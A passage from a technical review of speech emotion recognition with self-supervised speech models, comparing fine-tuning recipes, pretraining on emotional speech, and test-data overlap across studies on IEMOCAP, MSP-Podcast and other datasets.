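Fine-tuning wav2vec 2.0 for transcription makes its top layers even less useful for emotion recognition, and the classifier learned to give those layers less weight. Using all layers recovered most of the recall lost when using only the final layer, but recall was still lower than for the version without fine-tuning, by 3.4 points on IEMOCAP and 15.6 points on RAVDESS. The gap may be wider on RAVDESS because its sentences are always the same, so representing words well doesn't help.

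The penalty shrinks if researchers then fine-tune the model for emotion. In Wagner and colleagues' corrected table of IEMOCAP results, wav2vec 2.0 base has a speaker-independent accuracy (WA) of 71.0 percent when fine-tuned only for emotion, and 68.3 percent when first trained to transcribe speech. HuBERT-large has 73.0 percent either way.

Ma, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Behind the Scenes*, found an even larger recovery with Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model. They tested its audio encoder on IEMOCAP, with different speakers for training and testing. With the large-v2 encoder frozen, average recall was only 58.2 percent. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) raised it to 77.4 percent. With the newer large-v3, LoRA raised it from 43.3 to 76.7 percent. LoRA hardly changed the early layers and had most of its effect near the top. Learning to transcribe thus seems to leave emotional information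 in the network but make it hard to extract from the encoder's final output, although some of the recovered accuracy may come from the words.

### Pretrained against random weights

In a study released in 2022 and published in 2023, Wagner and colleagues fine-tuned seven pretrained models on an early release of MSP-Podcast, with 62 hours of speech for training and 21 hours from 60 speakers for testing. They based the loss on the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC), which was also their test measure. Five passes through the training data were enough. For comparison, they trained CNN14, a convolutional network that takes spectrograms as input, from scratch for 60 passes.

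Wagner and colleagues also trained the large wav2vec 2.0 network from random weights, to separate the effect of pretraining from that of the architecture. They trained it for up to 50 passes through the training data and updated the convolutional encoder, which they had frozen in the pretrained models. The table shows CCC on the podcast test set. The last column is the fine-tuned valence score minus the gain they report from fine-tuning.

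| Model | Hours of pretraining audio | Arousal | Dominance | Valence | Valence, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN14 | None | .658 | .564 | .248 | – |
| wav2vec 2.0 large, random weights | None | .624 | .471 | .123 | – |
| wav2vec 2.0 base | 960 | .717 | .629 | .482 | .300 |
| HuBERT base | 960 | .711 | .621 | .532 | .355 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 960 | .725 | .633 | .421 | .274 |
| HuBERT large | 60,000 | .739 | .655 | .636 | .416 |
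| wav2vec 2.0 large "robust" | 63,000 | .745 | .634 | .635 | .400 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large, VoxPopuli | 100,000 | .739 | .650 | .448 | .314 |
| XLS-R, smallest version | 436,000 | .723 | .632 | .359 | .325 |

Pretraining raises the "robust" model's CCC from .624 to .745 for arousal, from .471 to .634 for dominance, and from .123 to .635 for valence, compared with training the same architecture from random weights. Without pretraining, the transformer is worse than CNN14 on all three dimensions, so the architecture alone cannot explain the good results on podcasts. The gain of .121 for arousal is larger than the gap between CNN14 and the best model in the table, so Wagner and colleagues understate the improvement in arousal and dominance when they call it marginal.

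Almost all of the newer models' improvement over the best earlier system was in predicting valence, and their predictions of arousal were no better. That system, a non-transformer network cited by Wagner and colleagues, scored .745 for arousal and .655 for dominance, but only .377 for valence. Its developers had also pretrained it on unlabelled speech, using an older method, so this comparison shows the gain from the newer models rather than the gain from pretraining.

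Pretraining also reduces the need for labels. Wagner and colleagues kept only the bottom 12 layers of the "robust" model and fine-tuned it on smaller shares of the training data. With 5 percent of the data, or about three hours, the model scored .240 on valence, close to what CNN14 achieved with all 62 hours. It matched CNN14 on dominance with 10 percent of the data and beat it on arousal with 12.5 percent. With a quarter of the data, its arousal and dominance scores were within .02 of its scores with the full set, but its valence score was .558, compared with .638 with the full set.

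By 2025, valence was no longer clearly the weakest dimension. In *Lessons Learnt*, Tzeng, Su and colleagues (2025) report scores for a public competition's baseline, a WavLM model fine-tuned on a newer release of MSP-Podcast. The baseline's CCC was .653 for valence, .670 for arousal and .604 for dominance. Their own entry added a language model that processes the transcript, and it scored .695 for valence on a hidden test set, the best in the competition. The data differ from those in the 2022 study, so the lower arousal score does not mean models became worse.

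### How much fine-tuning adds

Wagner and colleagues also trained only the output layers while keeping each transformer frozen. Fine-tuning the transformer as well improved results on all three dimensions for every model. The gains ranged from .034 to .099 for arousal, from .042 to .114 for dominance and from .034 to .235 for valence. Valence gained most in six of the seven models, mainly because fine-tuning lets a model use the words. The exception was XLS-R, which gained only .034 on valence and .073 on dominance.

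The comparison probably exaggerates how much fine-tuning is needed, because it used only the final layer of the frozen models. Pepino and colleagues had already found that layer to be a poor choice for wav2vec 2.0. In *AdaLTM*, Lee, Chou and colleagues (2026) instead trained a classifier on a weighted average of all 24 layers of a frozen WavLM Large. They used MSP-Podcast with eight emotion categories and measured macro-F1, which combines recall with the share of a model's answers that are right, then averages over the emotions. The frozen model scored 34.5 percent and a fully fine-tuned WavLM Large scored 35.6 percent. These scores are for categories rather than valence, and the two models may not have been trained identically, but a frozen model can evidently come close to a fine-tuned one when its layers are chosen well.

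### Neither size nor hours is enough

Model size does not predict the results in the table. The base and large versions of wav2vec 2.0 were pretrained on the same 960 hours of audiobooks, yet the large one did worse on valence (.421 against .482) and barely better on arousal. In the published article, Wagner and colleagues listed 60,000 hours for the large model and wrote that they could not compare sizes directly, because no two of their models differed only in size. They later found that the large model had been pretrained on the 960 hours, which made this comparison possible.

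The correction also weakens one of their explanations. They attribute the "robust" model's advantage over wav2vec 2.0 large to its extra 3,000 hours of more varied speech, mostly telephone calls. But the "robust" model was also pretrained on 60,000 hours of audiobooks that weren't used for wav2vec 2.0 large, so either could be responsible. HuBERT large, pretrained only on audiobooks, did just as well on valence.

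Pretraining on more hours of audio does not guarantee a better result either. XLS-R was pretrained on by far the most audio but had the lowest valence score of the pretrained models. Its audio covers 128 languages, which may be a disadvantage on English podcasts. The pretraining task seems to matter as well, since HuBERT base scored .05 higher than wav2vec 2.0 base on valence with the same architecture and 960 hours of audio.

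The study's text lists HuBERT base as having the top valence score of .636, but its figures consistently show .636 for HuBERT large and .532 for HuBERT base. The mistake makes a model with 95 million parameters look as good as any of the models with 317 million.

A good recogniser does not need all the layers of a large model. Wagner and colleagues removed layers from the top of the "robust" model before fine-tuning it. With 12 of the 24 layers left, the valence score was .638, slightly above the full model's. It fell to .598 with 10 layers and .450 with 8, while the arousal score was still .721 with 8. They released the 12-layer version to the public. All these scores come from single training runs, so a difference of .01 means little.

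### Cheaper fine-tuning

Fine-tuning takes a lot of memory, partly because researchers usually process at least 32 clips at once. The CCC loss depends on the mean and spread of a group of predictions, and small groups give unstable estimates. Sampath, Tavernor and Mower Provost (2025), in *Efficient Finetuning for Dimensional Speech Emotion Recognition in the Age of Transformers*, found that even wav2vec 2.0 base did not fit on common graphics cards with 11 gigabytes of memory. They compared several ways of reducing the memory needed, using a 237-hour release of MSP-Podcast and five runs for each method.

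The simplest way to reduce the computation needed for fine-tuning is to update only the last few transformer layers. Another way is to use mixed precision, which does most of the arithmetic with 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones but keeps a full-precision copy of the weights so that small updates are not lost to rounding. Researchers also tried caching the output of the frozen layers. Since this output is always the same for a given clip, the computer can calculate it once, store it on disk and reuse it in each later pass.

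| Method | Arousal (CCC) | Valence (CCC) | Training time (hours) | Weights trained (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 layers | .637 | .567 | 2.98 | 90 |
| All 12 layers, mixed precision | .641 | .566 | 1.15 | 90 |
| Last 3 layers | .648 | .565 | 2.52 | 26 |
| Last 3 layers, mixed precision | .655 | .568 | 0.99 | 26 |
| Last 3 layers, mixed precision, cached | .639 | No significant change | 0.35 | 21 |
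| Last 2 layers, mixed precision | .645 | .507 | 0.98 | 19 |
| Last layer, mixed precision | .625 | .462 | 0.97 | 12 |
| LoRA | .623 | .506 | 2.48 | 0.3 |

Sampath and colleagues recommend updating only the last three layers, in mixed precision. This is as accurate as full fine-tuning, takes 67 percent less time and fits on the smaller graphics cards. Mixed precision alone cuts training time by 62 percent, whereas freezing nine layers cuts it by only 15 percent, because the frozen layers still have to process every clip on every pass. The main benefit of freezing them is lower memory use. LoRA also has to run every clip through the frozen layers, so it takes almost as long as updating three whole layers even though it trains only 300,000 weights.

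Caching removes the repeated work and brings the total time saved to 88 percent. It uses 113 gigabytes of disk space for each stored layer and slightly lowers arousal accuracy, probably because it changes when padding is added. Clips in a batch must have equal length, and caching pads them after the frozen layers instead of before. Sampath and colleagues ran the cached version on a different graphics card, so the time saved is approximate.

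Updating one or two layers was enough for arousal but not for valence, which matches the large valence gains from fine-tuning in the 2022 study. LoRA also kept arousal close to the result of full fine-tuning but lost .061 on valence.

*KanAdapter* (Phuong, Phuong and Tran, 2026) reports a much larger drop in performance from using LoRA instead of full fine-tuning. The paper adds a small trainable branch to every layer of a frozen WavLM Large. The branch compresses each frame to 128 numbers, transforms them with a ratio of two polynomials whose coefficients the model learns, and expands them again. An ordinary adapter uses a fixed function for the transformation. On the MSP-Podcast test set, the KanAdapter method had a macro-F1 of .329 with 16 million trained weights, against .332 for full fine-tuning with 331 million. AdaptFormer, an ordinary adapter, scored .231, and LoRA scored .182.

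The result for the new adapter is impressive, but the comparison with LoRA is not convincing. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, a frozen WavLM Large with no adaptation scored about .345. The two studies used different releases of the corpus and combined the layers differently, but LoRA starts from the same frozen weights and should not score so far below them. Phuong and colleagues used each task's default training settings for every method, which may not have suited LoRA. LoRA worked well in Ma and colleagues' experiments with Whisper, and researchers still use it. *ChildVox* (2026), a benchmark for children's speech, combines it with the weighted average of layers that Pepino and colleagues introduced.

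Lee and colleagues combine the weights of fine-tuned models. They subtract WavLM's original weights from those of a version fine-tuned for emotion, and the difference is called a task vector. They do the same for a version fine-tuned to transcribe podcasts. They then add both task vectors to the original model and learn, during training, how strongly to apply each one in each layer. This last stage trains only 460,000 weights, but the whole procedure takes considerable compute because it requires fine-tuning two complete models first.

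The results do not show that transcription helps. Average recall was 37.1 percent for the frozen model, 39.1 percent with the emotion changes alone, and 38.9 percent with both. Lee and colleagues describe the combination as synergy, but adding the transcription changes made no measurable difference. Their method does avoid the drop in recall, to about 29 percent, that came from training one model on both tasks at once. They attribute this drop to a conflict between the tasks, since emotion recognition depends on how a sentence is spoken, which should not affect a transcription.

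### Which recipe works best

No fine-tuning recipe is best for every model. In *Rethinking Speech Foundation Model Fine-tuning*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried eight recipes on nine versions of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM, using the emotion task from the SUPERB benchmark. When the classifier used the final layer, eight of the nine models were more accurate with the encoder and first four transformer layers frozen than with all weights updated. For WavLM Base+, freezing these layers raised accuracy from 49.2 to 65.4 percent. The exception was WavLM Large, whose accuracy fell from 73.6 to 70.1 percent. Its best result, 77.7 percent, came from updating all the weights and using the fourth-to-last layer. For HuBERT Large, the differences between the eight recipes were not statistically significant.

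Chance also affects scores greatly. With one recipe, wav2vec 2.0 base scored 67.5, 35.5 and 65.9 percent in three runs that differed only in their random starting point. Scores of about 35 percent also occur with other models, and probably mean that the recogniser gave the same answer for every clip. Zhou and colleagues conclude that many small published improvements come from a lucky combination of recipe, model and random starting point. The valence gain from pretraining is far too large to be explained by luck, and Wagner and colleagues saw little variation when they trained wav2vec 2.0 base three times on the much larger podcast corpus.

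Two details limit what we can conclude from the experiment about particular recipes. For all six wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT models, recipes that used a weighted average of layers had the same emotion accuracy, to four decimal places, as those that used the final layer. This suggests that the averaging did not take effect, so the results are not evidence against it. Also, one of the supposedly self-supervised models, wav2vec2-base-960h, is the speech recogniser that Wagner and colleagues used to transcribe their podcasts, and a transcription model would be expected to give poor results with the final layer, as it did.

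More efficient fine-tuning does not by itself shrink the finished recogniser, which matters if it has to run on a phone or a camera. One solution is distillation, in which a small "student" network learns to imitate a large "teacher". *AMRD* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses several self-supervised models as teachers, because the most reliable teacher varies from one batch of clips to the next. The student learns to match the teachers' emotion predictions and their measures of similarity between the clips in a batch. This beat learning from a single teacher in most tests, which covered four kinds of student network on IEMOCAP and CREMA-D, another acted dataset.

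## What does further pretraining on emotional speech add?

wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and data2vec learned mostly from volunteers reading audiobooks. Researchers also have hundreds of hours of emotional speech in existing datasets, and they can ignore the labels and continue pretraining on the recordings. Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *emotion2vec*, did this with data2vec 2.0, and accuracy on IEMOCAP rose by about three points. Other researchers' tests have found smaller gains or none on speech unlike emotion2vec's training data. Models that also learn from emotion labels, or from transcripts and acoustic measurements, have improved more.

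### How emotion2vec learns

Ma and colleagues started with the base version of data2vec 2.0, a more efficient successor to data2vec that had been pretrained on the 960 hours of speech in LibriSpeech. They trained it further on 262 hours of English speech from five emotion datasets: MSP-Podcast (113.5 hours), CMU-MOSEI (91.9 hours, from YouTube videos), MEAD (37.3 hours, acted), MELD (12.2 hours) and IEMOCAP (7.0 hours). The training didn't use the emotion labels, but labels still influenced the choice of clips. The IEMOCAP part has 5,531 clips, the same number as the common four-class version, which leaves out clips that annotators disagreed on or gave another label.

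As in data2vec, a student network learns to reproduce a teacher's output for the complete clip. Both start with data2vec 2.0's weights. The student's transformer processes only the visible frames. Random noise then fills the gaps, and a small convolutional decoder predicts the teacher's output for the hidden frames. The frame-level loss is the average squared error:

Frame loss = (1/M) Σ (tᵢ − sᵢ)²

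Here tᵢ and sᵢ are the teacher's and student's outputs for frame i, and the sum runs over the M masked frames. data2vec 2.0 already used this loss. Ma and colleagues added a second one for the clip as a whole, because emotion can show in the overall sound of a sentence as well as in local detail:

Utterance loss = (t̄ − ū)²

Here t̄ is the teacher's output averaged over all frames, and ū is the student's summary of the clip. Ma and colleagues describe three ways to compute this summary:

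- **Token embedding** adds one learned vector in front of the frames and uses the transformer's output at that position.
- **Chunk embedding** adds several such vectors and averages their outputs. The released model uses ten.
- **Global embedding** adds no vectors and averages the student's outputs for the frames.

The total loss is the frame loss plus α times the utterance loss, with α set to 1. The teacher's transformer follows the student's through the same moving average as in data2vec, while its convolutional encoder is a copy of the student's. At each update, the teacher keeps a share τ of its old weights, and τ rises from 0.999 to 0.99999, a final value ten times closer to 1 than in data2vec. At 0.99999, the teacher would need about 69,000 updates to close half the gap to a student whose weights stayed fixed. In the released settings, τ reaches this value after 20,000 of 100,000 updates,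 so the teacher changes very slowly for most of the training. The whole process takes about 62 hours on four GPUs.

Ma and colleagues write that each frame has a probability of 0.5 of starting a masked span of five frames. Taken literally, this would leave only 0.5⁵, or about 3 percent, of the frames visible. The released code instead uses 0.5 as the approximate share of frames to mask, and divides that number of frames by the span length to get the number of spans. A ten-second clip has 500 frames and gets about 50 spans, which mask roughly half of it, or somewhat less if they overlap. That share is close to the 49 percent masked in wav2vec 2.0, but each span lasts 100 milliseconds instead of 200.

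### Where the gain on IEMOCAP comes from

Ma and colleagues froze the finished model and trained a small classifier on its output, testing on one IEMOCAP session at a time. The table gives weighted accuracy (WA) for four emotions.

| Model | Further pretraining | WA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| data2vec 2.0 | None | 68.58 |
| data2vec 2.0 | Frame loss only | 70.85 |
| emotion2vec | Both losses | 71.79 |
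| data2vec 2.0 | Utterance loss only | 28.96 |
| Same network, random weights | Trained from scratch on the emotional speech | 61.34 |
| WavLM Large | None | 70.03 |
| Vesper-12 | Emotional speech, with WavLM Large as the starting point | 70.70 |

Further pretraining on emotional speech adds 3.21 points in total. Continuing data2vec 2.0's own task on the new recordings accounts for 2.27 of them. The utterance loss adds the other 0.94, or about 52 of the 5,531 clips. Ma and colleagues don't report the spread across training runs, so a gain this small could be due to chance.

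With the utterance loss alone, accuracy is 29 percent, about what a system would score by giving every clip the same common label. The network probably collapsed to nearly the same output for every clip, a known risk when a student learns from a moving-average teacher.

Starting from data2vec 2.0 instead of random weights adds 10.45 points, about three times the gain from further pretraining on emotional speech. The network trained from scratch did worse than an ordinary frozen wav2vec 2.0 base, which scored 63.43 percent. The 262 hours of emotional speech improved results when added to general pretraining, but were not enough to replace it.

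data2vec 2.0 was also an unusually good model to start from. Without any emotional speech, it was already 2.64 points more accurate than WavLM Base and about a point more accurate than HuBERT Large. Comparing emotion2vec directly with WavLM Base therefore makes the benefit of emotional speech look almost twice as large as it is.

The comparison with WavLM Large is still impressive, because emotion2vec has 94 million parameters and WavLM Large has 317 million. But WavLM Large can match emotion2vec if it is given a better classifier. Ma and colleagues cite a 23-million-parameter transformer that scored 71.80 percent on top of WavLM Large, the same as emotion2vec with a much simpler classifier.

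In *Vesper*, Chen, Xing and colleagues (2023) had earlier tried to make WavLM Large both smaller and better at recognizing emotion. Their 12-layer model copies every second transformer layer of WavLM Large, and their 4-layer model copies layers 1, 7, 13 and 19. The researchers then continued pretraining the models on emotional speech, with separate losses for the lower and upper layers and a third loss to keep acoustic information in the final output.

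Vesper's masking also depends on loudness. Chen and colleagues divide each frame's energy by the highest in the clip and discard frames at or below 0.2 as noise. They centre half of the masks on frames above 0.5, where they expect intense emotions such as anger, and half on frames between 0.2 and 0.5, where they expect subdued ones such as sadness. The rule takes little compute, but loudness also depends on the speech sound. Vowels are louder than most consonants even in a calm voice, so some of the benefit may come just from not masking silence.

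Vesper-12 beats WavLM Large by only 0.67 points on IEMOCAP, but it has about half as many parameters. Vesper-4 scored 68.40 percent with 64 million parameters, against 65.94 percent for WavLM Base with 95 million. These results are better evidence that a speech model can be made smaller without losing accuracy than that further pretraining on emotional speech makes it more accurate.

### Familiar recordings and familiar voices

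Ma and colleagues also list an IEMOCAP accuracy of 74.48 percent for emotion2vec, marked with an asterisk. For this figure they used the same session for validation and testing, as some earlier researchers had. They used the validation results to choose which version of the classifier to keep, so this setup favours the version that happens to do best on the test clips. It also leaves more clips for training. The change added 2.69 points, nearly as much as all the pretraining on emotional speech. When they held out one speaker at a time instead of one session, the same change added 4.70 points.

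Even the figure of 71.79 percent comes from audio the network had already processed, because the pretraining data included all of IEMOCAP, including the held-out session. The network could not learn the emotion labels from pretraining, but it could adapt to the ten actors' voices, the microphones and the scripted lines. The speaker-independent split kept the held-out session only out of the classifier's training. The same problem affects MELD, where accuracy rose from 48.92 to 51.88 percent.

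A clean test would repeat the pretraining without IEMOCAP. Dutta (2026), in *Acoustic and Semantic Modeling of Emotion in Spoken Language*, came close to this by continuing WavLM Base's usual pretraining for 200,000 steps on MSP-Podcast alone. Results on IEMOCAP improved, so emotional speech can help even when the pretraining data excludes the test recordings. However, results improved on only some of the datasets.

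Ma and colleagues present RAVDESS and SAVEE as evidence that emotion2vec generalises, because neither was in the pretraining data. But they split both datasets at random, so the same actors appear in training and test clips. The gains over data2vec 2.0 are also small. Accuracy rose from 81.04 to 82.43 percent on RAVDESS and from 83.13 to 84.38 percent on SAVEE, a difference of six clips on SAVEE. Unweighted average recall (UAR) on SAVEE fell from 82.94 to 82.30 percent.

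On the singing recordings in RAVDESS, the comparison between emotion2vec and WavLM Base can depend heavily on how the recordings are split between training and testing. Ma and colleagues split them at random and obtained a weighted F1 of 84.8 percent for emotion2vec, 33 points above WavLM Base at 52.1 percent. (Weighted F1 combines recall with the share of answers that are right, and weights each emotion by its number of clips.) Dutta tested both models on the same 1,012 recordings, but used different singers for training and testing, and emotion2vec scored 48.5 percent, two points below WavLM Base at 50.5 percent.

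The two tests differ in more than the split. Dutta's classifier used a weighted average of all layers, which may have helped WavLM, and was trained on somewhat fewer clips. Still, a 36-point drop is within the range that Baah-Mensah and Owusu found when they removed shared speakers from other recognisers' tests. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine whether emotion2vec discards speaker information, which a classifier could exploit when the same voices appear in training and testing.

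### Tests by other researchers

Dutta compared several frozen models on eight tasks, using the same kind of classifier and five random starts for each. All the datasets except MELD had different speakers for training and testing. The table gives weighted F1 in percent. CARE is Dutta's own model.

| Dataset | WavLM Base | data2vec | emotion2vec | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEMOCAP, 4 emotions | 65.9 | 62.7 | 67.5 | 69.4 |
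| IEMOCAP, 6 emotions | 51.7 | 46.0 | 54.1 | 55.0 |
| MELD | 45.6 | 41.9 | 47.6 | 48.1 |
| CMU-MOSI (positive or negative) | 64.1 | 59.7 | 66.5 | 66.7 |
| DAIC-WOZ (depression) | 63.2 | 67.8 | 61.6 | 68.5 |
| RAVDESS, singing | 50.5 | 38.5 | 48.5 | 60.1 |
| CaFE (acted French) | 66.6 | 48.8 | 59.3 | 77.0 |
| EmoDB (acted German) | 66.5 | 48.9 | 64.4 | 83.4 |
| Average | 59.3 | 51.8 | 58.7 | 66.0 |

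emotion2vec beats WavLM Base in the first four rows and loses in the other four. IEMOCAP and MELD were in its pretraining data, and CMU-MOSI consists of YouTube monologues much like the videos in CMU-MOSEI. Its advantage therefore seems limited to the kinds of recordings it learned from. On the French and German sets, the ranking is the reverse of the one Ma and colleagues found with random splits. emotion2vec does far better than data2vec on most tasks, but this says little about emotional speech because emotion2vec started from the stronger data2vec 2.0.

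*Steering Language Model to Stable Speech Emotion Recognition via Contextual Perception* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compares emotion2vec with data2vec 2.0 more directly, using a simple classifier trained on the final layer of each frozen model. emotion2vec had the higher average recall on five of the nine datasets tested, and data2vec 2.0 on the other four. Averaged over all nine, emotion2vec scored 52.0 percent and data2vec 2.0 scored 51.0 percent. On MELD, emotion2vec scored 1.6 points lower than data2vec 2.0, even though its pretraining had included that dataset.

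Other comparisons are no more favourable to emotion2vec. In *Learning Physiology-Informed Vocal Spectrotemporal Representations for Speech Emotion Recognition* (2026), it is less accurate than WavLM on a Russian dataset (43.9 against 50.0 percent) and slightly more accurate on a Polish one (77.0 against 75.0 percent). BEATs, a model pretrained on general sounds, is much more accurate than both, with 61.4 percent on the Russian dataset and 86.2 percent on the Polish one.

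Hayashizaki, Nose and colleagues (2025), in *PUNSER*, found emotion2vec less accurate than WavLM Large on all six of their datasets. This result deserves less weight because their classifier for emotion2vec may have been undertrained. They used a very low learning rate and stopped training after three passes without improvement. On IEMOCAP, their accuracy for emotion2vec was 58.7 percent, 13 points below the original figure, while WavLM Large lost only about 3 points.

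### emotion2vec+ learned from labels

The *emotion2vec+* model card describes three models that, unlike emotion2vec, were fine-tuned to output an emotion category directly. The "seed" version learned from 201 hours of academic datasets with emotion labels. The "base" version learned from 4,788 hours and the "large" version from 42,526 hours, both with machine-made labels that the developers filtered. Each version builds on the data of the one before, and the large one uses about a quarter of a 160,000-hour collection.

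A good score for emotion2vec+ therefore cannot be credited to self-supervised pretraining alone. The human labels used to train the seed version influence the later versions through the machine-made labels. The amount of audio also grew at each stage, and the large version has about 300 million parameters instead of 90 million. Any of these changes could explain an improvement over emotion2vec. Machine-made labels can also pass on the first model's mistakes, and filtering will not catch those the model made with high confidence.

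Overlap with test data is a bigger problem for emotion2vec+ than for the original model, because emotion2vec+ may have been trained on the test clips' labels as well as their audio. The seed version's data come from EmoBox, a benchmark that combines many of the datasets researchers use for testing. Anyone who tests emotion2vec+ on one of these datasets needs to check that the test clips were not in its labelled training data.

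Researchers do not always distinguish between the two kinds of model. Hayashizaki and colleagues, for example, list emotion2vec+ large among their self-supervised models. In their tests it did even worse than emotion2vec, with 45.2 percent accuracy on IEMOCAP, though the same doubts about their classifier training apply.

### Adding labels during pretraining

Zhao and colleagues directly tested whether emotion labels help. They think emotion2vec has trouble separating similar-sounding emotions, such as fear and sadness, because each of its losses is computed on one clip at a time. Their model, Emotion2Vec-S, keeps the frame and utterance losses and adds a contrastive loss. This loss raises the cosine similarity between embeddings of clips with the same emotion label and lowers it between those of clips with different labels.

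Zhao and colleagues trained on about 1,216 hours of labelled speech, mostly Chinese and English, and another 2,400 hours without labels. The labels for 785 of the labelled hours are machine-made. To produce them, the researchers ran emotion2vec+ large on the audio and a language model on the transcript, and kept the clips where the two labels matched.

A control model, Emotion2Vec-F, was trained on the same recordings as Emotion2Vec-S but without the contrastive loss. It was trained on about 14 times as much audio as the original emotion2vec, but its average recall was lower on eight of the nine datasets, with a mean of 49.5 percent compared with 52.0. Emotion2Vec-S beat the control on all nine and averaged 57.4 percent. In this experiment, more emotional speech without labels did not help, but adding labels raised the mean by about 8 points.

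Some of that gain comes from tests that resemble the training data. Emotion2Vec-S learned from labelled clips of ESD, a set of acted Chinese and English sentences, and Zhao and colleagues tested it on other clips from the same set. They also built one of the test sets, Emo-Emilia, with the automatic labelling method they used for training data, although at least two experts then checked each clip. Without ESD and Emo-Emilia, the mean advantage over the control falls from 7.9 to 4.9 points.

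The most convincing gain is on CASIA, an acted Chinese dataset that is not among the listed training sets. Average recall rose from 43.2 percent for the control to 63.0 percent. But on MELD, Emotion2Vec-S did worse than the original emotion2vec (21.3 against 23.2 percent), although it was trained on labelled MELD clips. Zhao and colleagues' statement that Emotion2Vec-S is consistently better than emotion2vec is therefore too strong.

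Hayashizaki and colleagues go further and argue for fully supervised pretraining. In their view, a model trained without labels cannot explicitly represent the type or degree of an emotion, because these depend on human judgement. They started from XEUS, a self-supervised model for thousands of languages, and trained its last six layers on 226 hours of labelled speech from ten datasets. The resulting model, PUNSER, predicts emotion categories and scores for valence, arousal and dominance.

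Few datasets have both kinds of label, so each clip counts only towards the losses for the labels it has. The total is:

Loss = 0.25 × category loss + 0.75 × dimension loss

The category loss is the usual one for classification, and the dimension loss is the sum of 1 − CCC over the three dimensions. Training on both kinds of label helped only slightly. On the validation data, the CCC for valence was .598 with both and .580 with dimensions alone, and accuracy for four emotions was 76.1 percent with both and 75.0 percent with categories alone.

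After pretraining, Hayashizaki and colleagues froze the transformer and trained the remaining small layers on six other datasets. The table compares PUNSER with XEUS, to which they added similar small layers. The category scores are averages of weighted accuracy and average recall over five datasets, with IEMOCAP counted twice because they tested on it with four emotions and with eight. The dimension scores are averages of CCC over three datasets.

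| Share of the new dataset's training clips | XEUS, categories | PUNSER, categories | XEUS, dimensions | PUNSER, dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | .426 | – | .129 |
| 1% | .276 | .458 | .177 | .410 |
| 10% | .352 | .488 | .497 | .578 |
| 100% | .514 | .557 | .611 | .647 |

Labelled pretraining helps most when there is very little new data. When both models are trained on 1 percent of the new dataset's clips, PUNSER's category score is .182 higher than XEUS's, but with all the clips the gap is only .043. Without any new clips, PUNSER's categories are still usable, but its dimension scores are nearly useless. Rating scales and annotators for the dimensions differ between datasets, so the model probably needs some examples to adjust.

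PUNSER's results do not show that labels work better than further self-supervised training, because Hayashizaki and colleagues did not continue XEUS's own pretraining on the same 226 hours, which would have been the equivalent of Zhao and colleagues' control. PUNSER's lead over emotion2vec is even harder to interpret, because XEUS beat emotion2vec in their tests before it had learned from any emotion labels. PUNSER also depends heavily on the annotators of MSP-Podcast, which supplied more than half of its training hours.

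### Different targets, no emotion labels

Dutta's model, CARE, learns from 230 hours of MSP-Podcast without emotion labels, but its prediction targets differ from those of WavLM and emotion2vec. It splits into two branches after six shared transformer layers. The acoustic branch predicts 256 features per frame, including pitch and the energy at different frequencies. These features come from PASE+, an older pretrained speech model.

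The semantic branch predicts a single embedding of what the speaker said. To make this target, Dutta transcribed the clips with Whisper, which got about 12.5 percent of the words wrong, fed the transcripts to RoBERTa, a language model pretrained on text, and averaged its outputs. The branch contains six frozen RoBERTa layers. Small trainable convolutional layers before and after each one adapt the speech frames to layers trained only on text. Training minimises the sum of the two branches' squared errors.

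CARE averages 66.0 percent on Dutta's eight tasks, 6.5 points more than HuBERT, the best general model of similar size. SALMONN-13B, a language model that takes audio as input and has roughly 80 times as many parameters as CARE, averages about the same, 65.6 percent, when Dutta trains the same kind of classifier on its layers. SALMONN-13B does better on IEMOCAP, MELD and CMU-MOSI, and CARE does better on the other four datasets.

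CARE has 160 million parameters, but its size does not explain all of the gain. With only the shared layers and acoustic branch, the model is as large as WavLM Base and starts from its weights, yet it averages 62.8 percent, against 59.3 for WavLM Base. On every dataset except IEMOCAP, it also beats the version of WavLM that Dutta had trained further on the same podcasts. The shared layers and semantic branch average 62.2 percent. The complete model does better than with either branch alone, so the two branches seem to capture partly different information.

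Dutta also trained CARE with random weights in place of WavLM's. CARE still averaged 63.4 percent, so with these targets, a few hundred hours of podcasts can replace much of WavLM's general pretraining. emotion2vec's network lost over 10 points on IEMOCAP when it started from random weights, whereas CARE lost only 2.7. The comparison somewhat favors CARE, because its semantic branch still started with RoBERTa's weights and its targets came from models already trained on far more data. One of these models, Whisper, was trained on transcribed speech, so CARE depends indirectly on human transcripts even though it needs no emotion labels.

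## Do the models respond to tone of voice or to words?

CARE has separate branches for sound and words, but wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT put both into one embedding, so an emotion score from them could depend on either. Tests show that fine-tuned models predict arousal and dominance from the voice, and the best ones predict valence largely from the words. Speech LLMs, which take audio as input and answer in text, often follow the words even when prompted to judge only the tone.

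### The same words in a neutral voice

Triantafyllopoulos, Wagner and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Speech Emotion Recognition Transformers for Linguistic Knowledge*, tested for reliance on words by removing the emotional tone. They transcribed MSP-Podcast clips with a speech recogniser and had a speech synthesiser read the transcripts. The synthetic voice rises and falls with the structure of a sentence but expresses no deliberate emotion. They then ran an emotion recogniser on the synthetic clips and compared its predictions with listeners' ratings of the original ones. The predictions should still match the ratings fairly well if the recogniser relies on words, but not if it relies on tone.

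The recogniser was the "robust" version of wav2vec 2.0, fine-tuned on podcasts. On synthetic clips, its CCC was .386 for valence, .041 for arousal and .048 for dominance, compared with the .635, .745 and .634 that Wagner and colleagues report for the original recordings. The model kept more than half of its valence score without any emotional tone, even though about a third of the words in the transcripts were wrong. Its arousal and dominance scores fell almost to zero, so the words alone give it almost no information about either.

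With the transformer frozen, all three scores on synthetic speech were close to zero (.014 to .024). The frozen model had a valence score of .400 on real recordings, which suggests it was using the voice. But both versions used only the final layer. The middle layers of wav2vec 2.0 represent phonemes better than the final layer does, so a frozen model with a weighted average of layers might be able to use the words too.

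Wagner and colleagues had already run a similar test on eight models, using Google's synthesiser and human transcripts, which covered about 55 percent of the test clips. They also gave each fine-tuned transformer the words directly, by combining its embedding with an embedding of an automatic transcript from BERT, a language model for text. The table shows CCC for valence.

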